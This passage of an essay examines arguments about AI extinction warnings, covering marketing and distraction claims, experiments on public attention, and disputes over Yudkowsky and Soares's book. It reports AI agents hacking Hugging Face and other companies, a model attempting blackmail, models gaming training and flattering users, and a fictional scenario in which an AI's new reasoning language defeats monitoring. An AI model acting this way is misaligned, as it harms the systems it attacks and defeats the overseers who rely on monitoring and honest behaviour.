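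One article can contain both kinds of criticism. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a claim about motive in its title, but it also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Seymour thinks that warners call a regular pattern of behaviour a "goal" and then treat the goal as a cause. This is an objection to Grace's first premise. Warners can answer, as with Stockfish, that regular behaviour is enough to beat people, whatever we call it. Neither the objection nor the answer depends on whether warners profit from their warnings.

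### Experts and their numbers

The science writer Philip Ball, who thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, makes two complaints about the September coverage that hold up whatever the warners' motives were. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, asks how Hubinger arrived at his number, which "seems plucked out of thin air". Writing in Prospect, he also takes up the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about whom the news treats as an expert. People in the industry get a respectful hearing whether they are thrilled or terrified, while critics go into a "sceptics box".

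Bender has a point. Someone who trains AI models knows a good deal about what the models can do and how they misbehave. But a story that ends in extinction also involves laboratories, power grids and armies, and an AI researcher may know no more about these than the viewers do. Broadcasters should invite people who know about those subjects.

Ball sometimes presses the point too far. In Prospect he suggests that Coxon and Hubinger "might be mere foot soldiers", although Hubinger leads a research team. He also holds Hinton's views on machine consciousness against him, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Ball complains that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill us, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a story that required no inside knowledge. That is a fair criticism of Coxon as a witness, but it also means that people can assess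 the story without trusting Coxon.

The complaint about numbers has wide support. The newsletter Big Technology, which rejects the marketing theory, calls the insiders' percentages guesswork that merely looks mathematical. Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who says such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on assumptions nobody can test. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in them too. Hubinger's figure shows how worried he is, but his post gives no working that anyone could check.

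But a number without a method doesn't show that the true risk is low. Hiltzik goes from Vermeer's remark to stating flatly that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind. He has some support, since Vermeer and his RAND colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that each route to extinction would need human action and face serious obstacles. Yet in the passage Hiltzik quotes, they write that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". He adds that they thought the threats probably should be ruled out, which a careful reader would check in the paper before repeating.

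Price defends rough numbers because risk managers seldom have better ones. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He suggests a crude upper limit, borrowed from airline safety, of about one in ten million for a danger to the whole species. Both 10 per cent and 1 per cent are far above that limit, so by this standard it hardly matters which figure Hubinger should have given.

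Anyone could abuse this rule to demand attention by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But Ball is questioning those probabilities, so the reply works only for readers who already find them somewhat credible. Also, nobody has yet designed a superintelligence, whereas the shuttle engineers had designed the part that failed, an advantage Price acknowledges.

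### Are the warnings marketing?

Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The idea is that warning about a machine powerful enough to kill everyone also makes it sound valuable. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* claims that the industry keeps issuing such warnings because "it excites investors". The article calls it curious that the alarm came when Anthropic was planning to go public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. Neither piece rules out sincerity, and Seymour says he doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith.

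Coxon's assurance that he was not pulling a marketing stunt does not settle the question, because a marketer would say the same. Working out what the marketing theory predicts is more useful. If the theory is right, the warnings should come mainly from people who profit from AI, and they should help AI companies sell products or raise money.

Coxon doesn't fit the first prediction well. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he said he left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises. He may gain in other ways, since Big Technology notes that speaking out can lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Hubinger fits better because he still works at Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, fits better still.

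Many other people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Bostrom is a philosopher, Russell is a professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls hearing these warnings more than a decade ago, when AI was "still basically an abstract notion". Many of the people giving them already worked in the field, but they had little to advertise.

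Some people who profit from AI question the warnings about it. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and wanted attention on its current problems. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Executives with an interest in selling AI may either warn about it or dismiss the warnings, so that interest doesn't explain either position very well.

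Seymour has an answer to the point about history. Fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently acquired. An idea that began among philosophers can later be used to raise money. The same history helps explain why people who fear the technology keep building it, which many readers take as proof of bad faith. The builders think that if they stop, somebody less careful will build it first. This belief is very convenient for them, but they could still hold it honestly.

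On the second prediction, Big Technology says that if this was marketing, "it's a massive failure." Politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lennard (2026) reports in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks also fell in the days of the warnings. This counts slightly against her own suspicion of the executives, though share prices move for many reasons.

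The evidence on the other side mostly concerns what happened after earlier warnings. The New Republic says that AI executives have often raised enormous sums soon after issuing one. Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear.

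A leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares, included a warning that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Hiltzik suggests that Anthropic may have thought it prudent to include this, may have been "doom-bragging", or may have wanted to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The third reason is a little odd, because the loss is disclosed in the same document. Another possible explanation is legal. Fortune (2026) points out that companies have to disclose risks in a prospectus, perhaps including existential ones. A lawyer might insist on the warning whatever anyone at Anthropic believes, so it is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

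Companies also care about which laws they get. Critics quoted by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. The Nature editorial said almost the reverse, that talk of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Both claims could be true of different laws. A big company might welcome a licence that start-ups can't afford and fight a bill that would make it pay for accidents. But a critic has to say which law the company wants, because otherwise the accusation will fit anything the company does.

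In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown. A slowdown that binds everyone could cost the leading companies revenue, but it would also stop their rivals from catching up. A company that stopped alone would fall behind, so doing that would be much better evidence that it meant what it said. On the whole, marketing may explain some executives' statements, but it doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well.

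### Are the warnings a religion?

The computer scientist Cal Newport suggests that leading AI developers see themselves as prophets, trying to summon a "digital deity" that will heal the world or destroy it. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes the stages of a prophecy as discontent and a warning, then a time of trials, then a moment when humanity's survival is at stake. The resemblance to prophecy also bothers some people who warn about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks people not to think about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way".

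But true warnings can follow the same pattern. Someone who warned in 2015 of a pandemic was discontented with public health, foretold a disaster and urged people to prepare. O'Connell, who didn't believe the warners he met, called them "the Cassandras of Silicon Valley", but in the myth Cassandra's prophecies were true. Optimists about AI fit the pattern too. Religion News Service (2026) describes "accelerationists", who mostly think the existential risk is low and expect unregulated AI to bring about a utopia.

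The comparison becomes useful when it raises a question that evidence can answer. People who treat a belief as sacred tend to punish doubters and to explain away predicted dates that pass without incident. A reader can check a particular person's record for both habits, and will find that people who warn about AI differ. Newport also raises an objection unrelated to faith. He thinks agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own because their abilities are too uneven and limited. Whether or not he is right, his claim is about the machines, and it deserves a reply that addresses what they can do.

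### The distraction argument

A warning can be honest and correct and still take attention from something more urgent. Lennard writes that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the harms AI already does. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, making a similar point: "If we build regulations around a future fantasy", we lose sight of where the power lies. The harms that concern these critics include fraud, deepfakes, job losses, pollution from data centres and the use of AI in war.

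Lennard thinks the timing of the executives' statements is suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The earlier warnings make this less persuasive. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, so he had no backlash to deflect. Lichtenberg thinks the backlash may even have increased interest in the warnings in 2026, since people already angry about AI may have been readier to listen to Coxon. In one recent poll, 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

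Hiltzik and Ball make a related complaint, that the warnings shift blame from people to machines. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally have prevented the hacking. This is a good reason not to say that the software "went rogue", but it isn't very reassuring, since people who are careless with today's systems may be careless with stronger ones. Swoboda and colleagues add that if every failure of control counts as a human failing, then "the real danger is human" is true by definition and doesn't help us estimate how big the danger is.

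They also put the distraction argument into premises, drawing on Nature's editorial and other popular pieces:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation; it lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
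2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask three things about each effect.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Investment has grown | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler cause | Not necessarily, since money can also go to current problems |
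| Executives dominate | They are prominent, but academics and politicians speak too | Their wealth and power are likelier causes | Self-regulation could, but companies seek it anyway |
| Companies frame the debate | Limited evidence; Google withdrew an image tool over biased pictures | Companies seem to use other methods, such as restrictive staff agreements | Somewhat, if companies play down current harms |
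| Politicians target future AI | Little sign; California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | The same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always fixed and a law against present harms may also reduce future ones. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from a model's training data may help today's users but do nothing to prevent a takeover. They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported".

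That verdict is reasonable, but an unsupported claim can still be true. One governor's decisions show that a politician can deal with both kinds of risk, not that most do. One co-author's job at the Future of Life Institute doesn't affect the logic, which anyone can check, but readers have to trust the choice of examples.

Like De Morgan's composite opponent, the reconstruction has the fault of combining different critics' claims into one argument, though Swoboda and colleagues say openly that they don't attribute the whole argument to any one critic. Stilgoe's remark is conditional and depends only on the effect on regulation. Lennard's headline calls the warnings a distraction, but her main point is that they are convenient for executives. Showing that ChatGPT caused the investment boom doesn't answer either critic.

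Not all critics of the industry see the two concerns as competing. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and asks why private companies should have such power.

### Testing distraction with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards.

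They assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, with opening sentences, about existential risk from AI. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

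If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the group who read nothing. The table shows how far their ratings differed. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of tests, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 before treating a difference as more than chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Difference | Adjusted P |
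|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences go against the distraction argument. The exception, in Study 2, fell just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in Study 3 still thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so.

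The title says these narratives "do not distract", which is a little stronger than the finding. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, and in a University of Zurich press release Hoes says talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention away from present ones. The impact ratings also look like a crude measure, because participants scored existential risks about the same as immediate ones, which is strange if the outcome is extinction.

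A bigger limitation is that participants can rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. They can give ten out of ten to both extinction and deepfakes, but a foundation that spends a grant on one can't spend that money on the other. The earlier studies also included rankings and a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing weeks of coverage, as happened after Coxon's resignation.

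### Funding, laws and front pages

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about funding, regulators' attention or whose expertise institutions listen to. Critics such as Lennard and Stilgoe worry mainly about institutions, so citing Hoes and Gilardi against them answers a different claim.

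Swoboda and colleagues mention that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive money. This rules out a collapse in funding, but those organisations might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. A better test would be to follow particular funders and see what they cut when they began paying for work on existential risk.

The evidence about legislation is also thin. Bareis and colleagues report critics' view that bills such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, steered American debate towards speculative threats, but they don't name any measure against a present harm that failed as a result. They also say the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy through their ties to Vice President JD Vance. That is hard to believe of Andreessen, whom they themselves call an accelerationist.

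Editors' choices would be the easiest to study. Someone could count the articles on deepfakes, data centres and AI job losses in a dozen newspapers in the months before and after 8 September 2026. The total matters more than the share, because a rush of stories about extinction would shrink every other topic's share even if editors dropped nothing. If the total fell, Lennard and Stilgoe would have evidence that a survey of readers can't provide.

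## When an accusation of straw-manning fails

A critic who attacks an extreme claim is not straw-manning if somebody made that claim. The critic may still be weak-manning, which means passing off a poor argument as the other side's best. That charge also fails if the claim comes from someone prominent, the critic names that person, and the critic doesn't treat the refutation as an answer to everyone else.

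Suppose a bestselling diet book says that sugar causes every cancer. A doctor can reasonably spend a whole column rebutting that claim, because many readers will have believed it, and naming the book lets them check the doctor's account. The doctor goes wrong only if he or she concludes that sugar is harmless. The doctor doesn't need to find a better book first, since a crude claim with a large audience may need an answer more urgently than a careful one that few people have read.

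These conditions cover only the choice of target. A critic who picks a fair one can still misreport it.

### A book that means its title

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a fair target for criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that it reached number eight on Apple's nonfiction list and number two in Britain. He also reprints a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast told Soares that the title didn't "hide the ball".

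Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, but it leaves out a condition. The fuller sentence, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes in part, is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Given that condition, they are close to certain, and they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that such a machine's preferences would match ours. Even Mowshowitz, who admired the book, would put "probably" before "dies". A critic who attacks the near-certainty is not straw-manning Yudkowsky and Soares, because they believe it.

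Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* goes a little further. The reviewer says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. The first "inevitably" is the bigger change, because it replaces the condition "if anyone builds it" with a prediction that someone will. Yudkowsky and Soares may well think that someone will if nobody intervenes, but they want governments to intervene, and the reviewer describes their proposed ban a few paragraphs later. With invented figures, a person who sees a 60 per cent chance that somebody builds the machine, and a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies if so, puts the overall chance at 57 per cent, whereas the reviewer's wording implies 100 per cent.

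The second "inevitably" is closer to the book, though it drops the condition about current techniques. According to a review in Arc, Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable.

Neither change does much for the reviewer's main objection, which is that they define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world and so assume from the start that a clever machine will act. Google Maps predicts a commute but can't drive the car. That objection works just as well against the corrected sentence, so the reviewer has made an error but hasn't built a straw man. (The further claim that language models "have no ability to act in the world" looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewer had allowed for agents, but thought that the parts which plan and act were conventional software that people could understand.)

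### The Mechanize essay

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. Critics tell them that this will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the founders say they would like to reply but have "no standard argument to respond to", because no single text unites people who work on AI safety. They therefore answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they think comes closest to a canonical case.

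Barnett and colleagues have three main objections, the first of which is about evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why AI systems would acquire bad goals contains an imaginary dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research. Their online supplement does list six kinds of real misbehaviour, such as a Claude model attempting blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human faults, so they count against the theory that AI systems develop alien drives.

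Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally surprising goals. But evolution can change a brain only through its genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think that training is more like bringing up a child, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

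Last, they object to the claim that humanity gets only one try. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in the position of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. During that time, people could find and correct faults.

The essay is fair in form. It names its opponents and quotes them at length, including passages that a less scrupulous critic would have cut. But one paraphrase is doubtful. Barnett and colleagues write that Y&S's theory "would most naturally predict" chatbots plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, catch them doing. The theory doesn't predict this of weak systems. S.K., who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, points out that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

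But the correction raises the question of what would count as evidence that strong systems will be safe, if good behaviour by weak ones does not. Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating in today's models as support for their theory, so they also have to say what today's models could do that would count against it. Until they do, the correction strengthens the charge that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

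Barnett and colleagues also dismiss one of the book's analogies too quickly. To show that slow progress wouldn't help, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people trying to enslave dragons, which will roast their masters once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether the speed of their growth matters. But their own comparison is with people made superhumanly clever by many generations of genetic engineering, who don't exist either.

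### Which better version?

After somebody reposted the essay on a discussion forum, one reader objected to the choice of book, arguing that if no single text represents the people who warn about AI, a critic should consult several and answer the best form of the argument. Another reader asked which version was better and how it differed from the book's. The first suggested Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a machine's goals can be disastrous just by differing from what people collectively want, even if they aren't alien. The second replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

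Which version of the argument a critic should address depends on whom the critic wants to refute. To refute Yudkowsky and Soares, it is enough to address their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say in *Resources for Introduction*, part of its online supplement, that they wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument", so their defenders can't fault a critic for relying on it alone.

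But Barnett and colleagues began with a larger group, everyone who says that their work will destroy the world. Alexander, reviewing the same book, contrasts its authors' institute with "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate, cautious approach. Grace's outline is a better version of the argument for the larger group. Its gradual route to disaster doesn't depend on humanity having only one try. The point that AI faults look human still bears on Grace's second premise, about bad goals. The point about Microsoft has less force, because in Grace's gradual version people may correct one fault after another and still lose control.

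The essay's final paragraph is rightly only about Yudkowsky and Soares. Just before it, however, Barnett and colleagues say that the most plausible future risks from AI are those with "direct precedents in existing AI systems". This is a conclusion about AI in general, and refuting one book can't establish it. The title of Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, could lead readers to the same mistake, since it presents one book's argument as "the case".

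### Collier's review and a rebuttal

Some of the book's sharpest critics share its worries. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier says she is seriously worried about superintelligent AI. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI that is less capable than people to AI that is far more capable. She thinks their argument needs it, because if progress is continuous, researchers can apply what they learn from each generation of systems to the next, and failure is no longer certain.

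Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now leads as president. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms replies that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, and that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much until humanity has lost control. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can learn a great deal from earlier space missions but still get only one attempt.

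Some quotations in *Contra Collier on IABIED* don't match Collier's review as it now stands because she has revised it. The review now mentions "an earlier version of this essay". The quotations accurately reproduce the old wording, which called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and that it was "not accurate". She still maintains that the scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

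One sentence Collier wrote in support of this can be checked against the book. In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic leaves an AI named Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Collier wrote, "It develops neuralese", using a nickname for reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. Another participant objected and quoted the book, which shows that her sentence is false. Sable already reasons this way when the night begins, because its makers found that the method works better and couldn't do without it.

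The same participant also quoted a later passage, in which Sable's thoughts end up in "something of a different language" because it has formed new concepts. At that point the company's monitoring stops working. A third participant noticed that this does the job Collier wanted her sentence to do, since the story still has a sudden change that defeats the safeguards. She had got the detail wrong, but correcting it leaves her objection standing. (The same participant thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had a good answer, because a quite ordinary update could also happen to break the monitoring.)

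Two statements still in the review are harder to defend. Collier says that the book's policy proposals rest on a belief that the danger will come from "a single superintelligent AI". Harms quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that "it doesn't have to be just one AI" and that they could have told a story about thousands. Collier also says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that studying current systems "can teach us anything at all", but Harms notes that they call the researchers who try to read those systems' inner workings "heroes". Collier could have said instead that they think such work is nowhere near enough.

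Collier's objection to the book's certainty still stands after all these corrections. She would accept the claim "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die", but, as she told Harms, that isn't the book's title. Harms answers part of this by defining "it" as a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers didn't intend, that is capable of taking over the world. Such a machine could, by definition, take over. Collier replies that the definition hides the disputed step, because a machine might far exceed human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity. The biologists she has consulted doubt that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow experiments.

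### Retreating and reinforcing

People who defend an extreme claim are often tempted to swap it for another one. In the best-known form of this swap, the motte-and-bailey, someone asserts a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger has left. The name comes from a type of medieval castle with a pleasant yard that was hard to defend, the bailey, and a mound with a tower where everyone could take refuge, the motte.

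S.K. comes close to this at the end of the reply to Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues had written that admitting specific risks is very different from concluding that AI will inevitably kill everyone. S.K. asks them to suppose that a superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of creating a utopia, and says that building one still wouldn't be a good idea. Many people would agree, but this is the motte, because a 20 per cent chance can support "nobody should build it" without supporting "everyone dies". S.K. did not write the book and was only supposing, so this is at most half of the manoeuvre. It would be complete if S.K. then treated the title as defended.

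The retreat also affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands to train a leading model. A 20 per cent risk might justify that rule or only a milder one, but the argument for the rule has to start from 20 per cent.

A critic who alleges a motte-and-bailey has to show that the same person made both claims. Harms says in a footnote that he and some of his colleagues are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, which is an ordinary disagreement between different people.

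Critics can also overstate their case. Barnett and colleagues say both that Yudkowsky and Soares "present no evidence for their theory" and that the theory has "an extraordinarily weak evidential foundation". They can defend only the second claim, because they list six lines of evidence themselves. A commenter under the reposted essay made much the same complaint, calling the book's evidence weak but meaningful.

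An "iron man" is the reverse of a straw man. A defender replaces someone's argument with a stronger one that the person never made, so that critics of the original seem to have missed the point. S.K.'s argument could be used this way. In answer to the objection that AI misbehaviour looks human, S.K. supposes that AI systems do have human drives, and says that giving them good values might then be no easier than preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. This may be a better argument than the book's, but the book says that the drives will be alien. Another commenter under the essay held that anyone who argues this way has "moved on" from Yudkowsky and Soares and should acknowledge it. An accusation that Barnett and colleagues misrepresented the book by not answering S.K.'s version would therefore fail.

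The forum reader who wanted a better version came closer to making that accusation. This reader had discussed the book with friends, found its flaws and repaired them with ideas from elsewhere, and wished that Barnett and colleagues had done the same. The result might have been more interesting, but it would have answered the repaired argument of the reader and friends instead of the one in the book.

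Strengthening an argument openly is fine. Harms offered his "best attempt" at Collier's reasoning about gradual progress, labelled it as his own reconstruction and asked for corrections. Collier replied that she had meant that gradual progress gives humanity a fair chance, not that it makes success certain. She also advised readers to skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts for "the real argument". That isn't an iron man either, because Yudkowsky wrote those posts.

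### "Deniers"

People who warn about AI risk also use a label, "deniers", that can misrepresent the people it is applied to. It appears in the headline of *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which The Nation ran in September 2026, though an editor may have written the headline. The article opens with the summer's hacking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, four break-ins by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's.

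Pinker had objected to a similar word, "denialism", in 2019. In the email published on Why Evolution Is True, he accused Torres of applying it to his position in order to "steal some of the firepower" of the phrase "climate denialism". He wrote that climate change is real and that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept it, whereas the threat to humanity's existence from AI is "completely hypothetical".

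He was right that to deny something, in this sense, is to refuse to accept what the evidence has established, and nobody has established that AI will destroy humanity. But he weakened the point by adding that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. In the AI Impacts surveys, too many researchers were concerned for that to be true, though they agreed far too little to justify a comparison with climate science.

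The Nation's headline is harder to judge because "AI risk" can mean several things. It covers attacks by AI agents, which are a documented fact, since the companies themselves disclosed several of the break-ins. It also covers the forecast that such agents will exterminate us, which a person can doubt without denying that the attacks happened. Readers who have just heard researchers talk about extinction are likely to think of the forecast.

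A reader who sees someone called an "AI risk denier" should therefore check what that person denies. Pinker now says that the dangers of AI are real. Barnett and colleagues describe chatbots' flattery, and their exploitation of loopholes to score well in training, as "certainly concerning". They reject the prediction of extinction, and a writer who calls them deniers attributes to them a position much harder to defend than their own.

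## How common misrepresentation is and whether it persuades

Haggstrom's charge that Pinker misleads "systematically" about existential risk is a claim about frequency. So are the claims that critics always straw-man people who warn of these risks, and that those people constantly quote their critics out of context. A few good examples can't support such claims. The disputes over Pinker, Beckstead and Yudkowsky led to judgments about particular passages, but to no estimate of how often popular writers report their opponents correctly.

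### Why the known cases give no rate

Known cases alone don't show how common misrepresentation is, because they are only some of the distorted passages and don't show how many passages there are in total. Suppose people have documented 20 distortions in popular writing about catastrophic risk. If that writing contains 200 passages in which one side describes the other, at least 10 per cent are distorted. If it contains 20,000, the documented cases make up only 0.1 per cent, and nobody has checked the rest.

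The people who found the known cases were looking for faults, usually in an opponent's work. A reader who checks a column and finds that it reports Bostrom's argument accurately has nothing to publish, so accurate passages go unrecorded.

Most of the accused are famous as well. Pinker was worth checking because so many people read him. Famous authors may have better editors than other writers, but they may also be more willing to write about subjects they don't know well, so their error rate could be higher or lower than the average columnist's.

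Medical researchers have met the same problem. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined studies of how accurately medical authors cite their sources. They excluded studies that traced the citations of a single paper because of the risk of selection bias. People are more likely to do such a study when they have already noticed that others keep getting the paper wrong.

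### Misquotation in medical journals

Medicine is the closest comparable field in which misrepresentation of sources has been measured. Researchers there call any claim backed by a reference a "quotation", even if it paraphrases the source. They check each one by seeing whether the source supports the claim.

Researchers who check citations usually call an error major if the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one of Baethge and Jergas's examples, an author wrote that "immediate memory span is intact" in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong without contradicting the claim, as when another author referred to 42 patients but the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

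The 2025 review covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations. About 16.9 per cent of the quotations were wrong, and 8.0 per cent were seriously wrong. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and accuracy did not improve over that period.

An earlier review reported a higher error rate, mostly because it calculated the rate differently. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and put the share of wrong quotations at 25.4 per cent, with 11.9 per cent seriously wrong. Many of those studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but authors often cite the same reference more than once. Baethge and Jergas later found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. At that average, 25 errors in a paper with 100 references would be an error rate of 25 per cent per reference but 16 per cent per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated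 the rate for the 28 old studies using quotations, it dropped to 17.0 per cent. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5 per cent.

The correction involves some guesswork because 22 of the 46 studies didn't report how many quotations they had checked, so Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number. The studies that needed no estimate gave a higher rate, 21.5 per cent. Results also vary so much between studies that, by Baethge and Jergas's calculation, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent. So "one in six" is a reasonable average for medicine, but a poor prediction for any one journal and a worse one for newspapers.

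Errors could be more common in popular writing than in medicine. A medical author usually cites a paper to support their own claim, while a critic describes an opponent's view in order to refute it, which is easier if the view sounds silly. But medical papers also contain many figures that are easy to copy wrongly, and newspaper columns contain few.

Medical papers also give a reference for most of their factual claims, while a columnist may write only "some experts fear", which leaves no source to check. None of the medical studies tried to count missing references, so their method would miss every hollow man. It would also miss a weak man, because it would find no error if a columnist accurately quoted the least sensible person warning about the risk.

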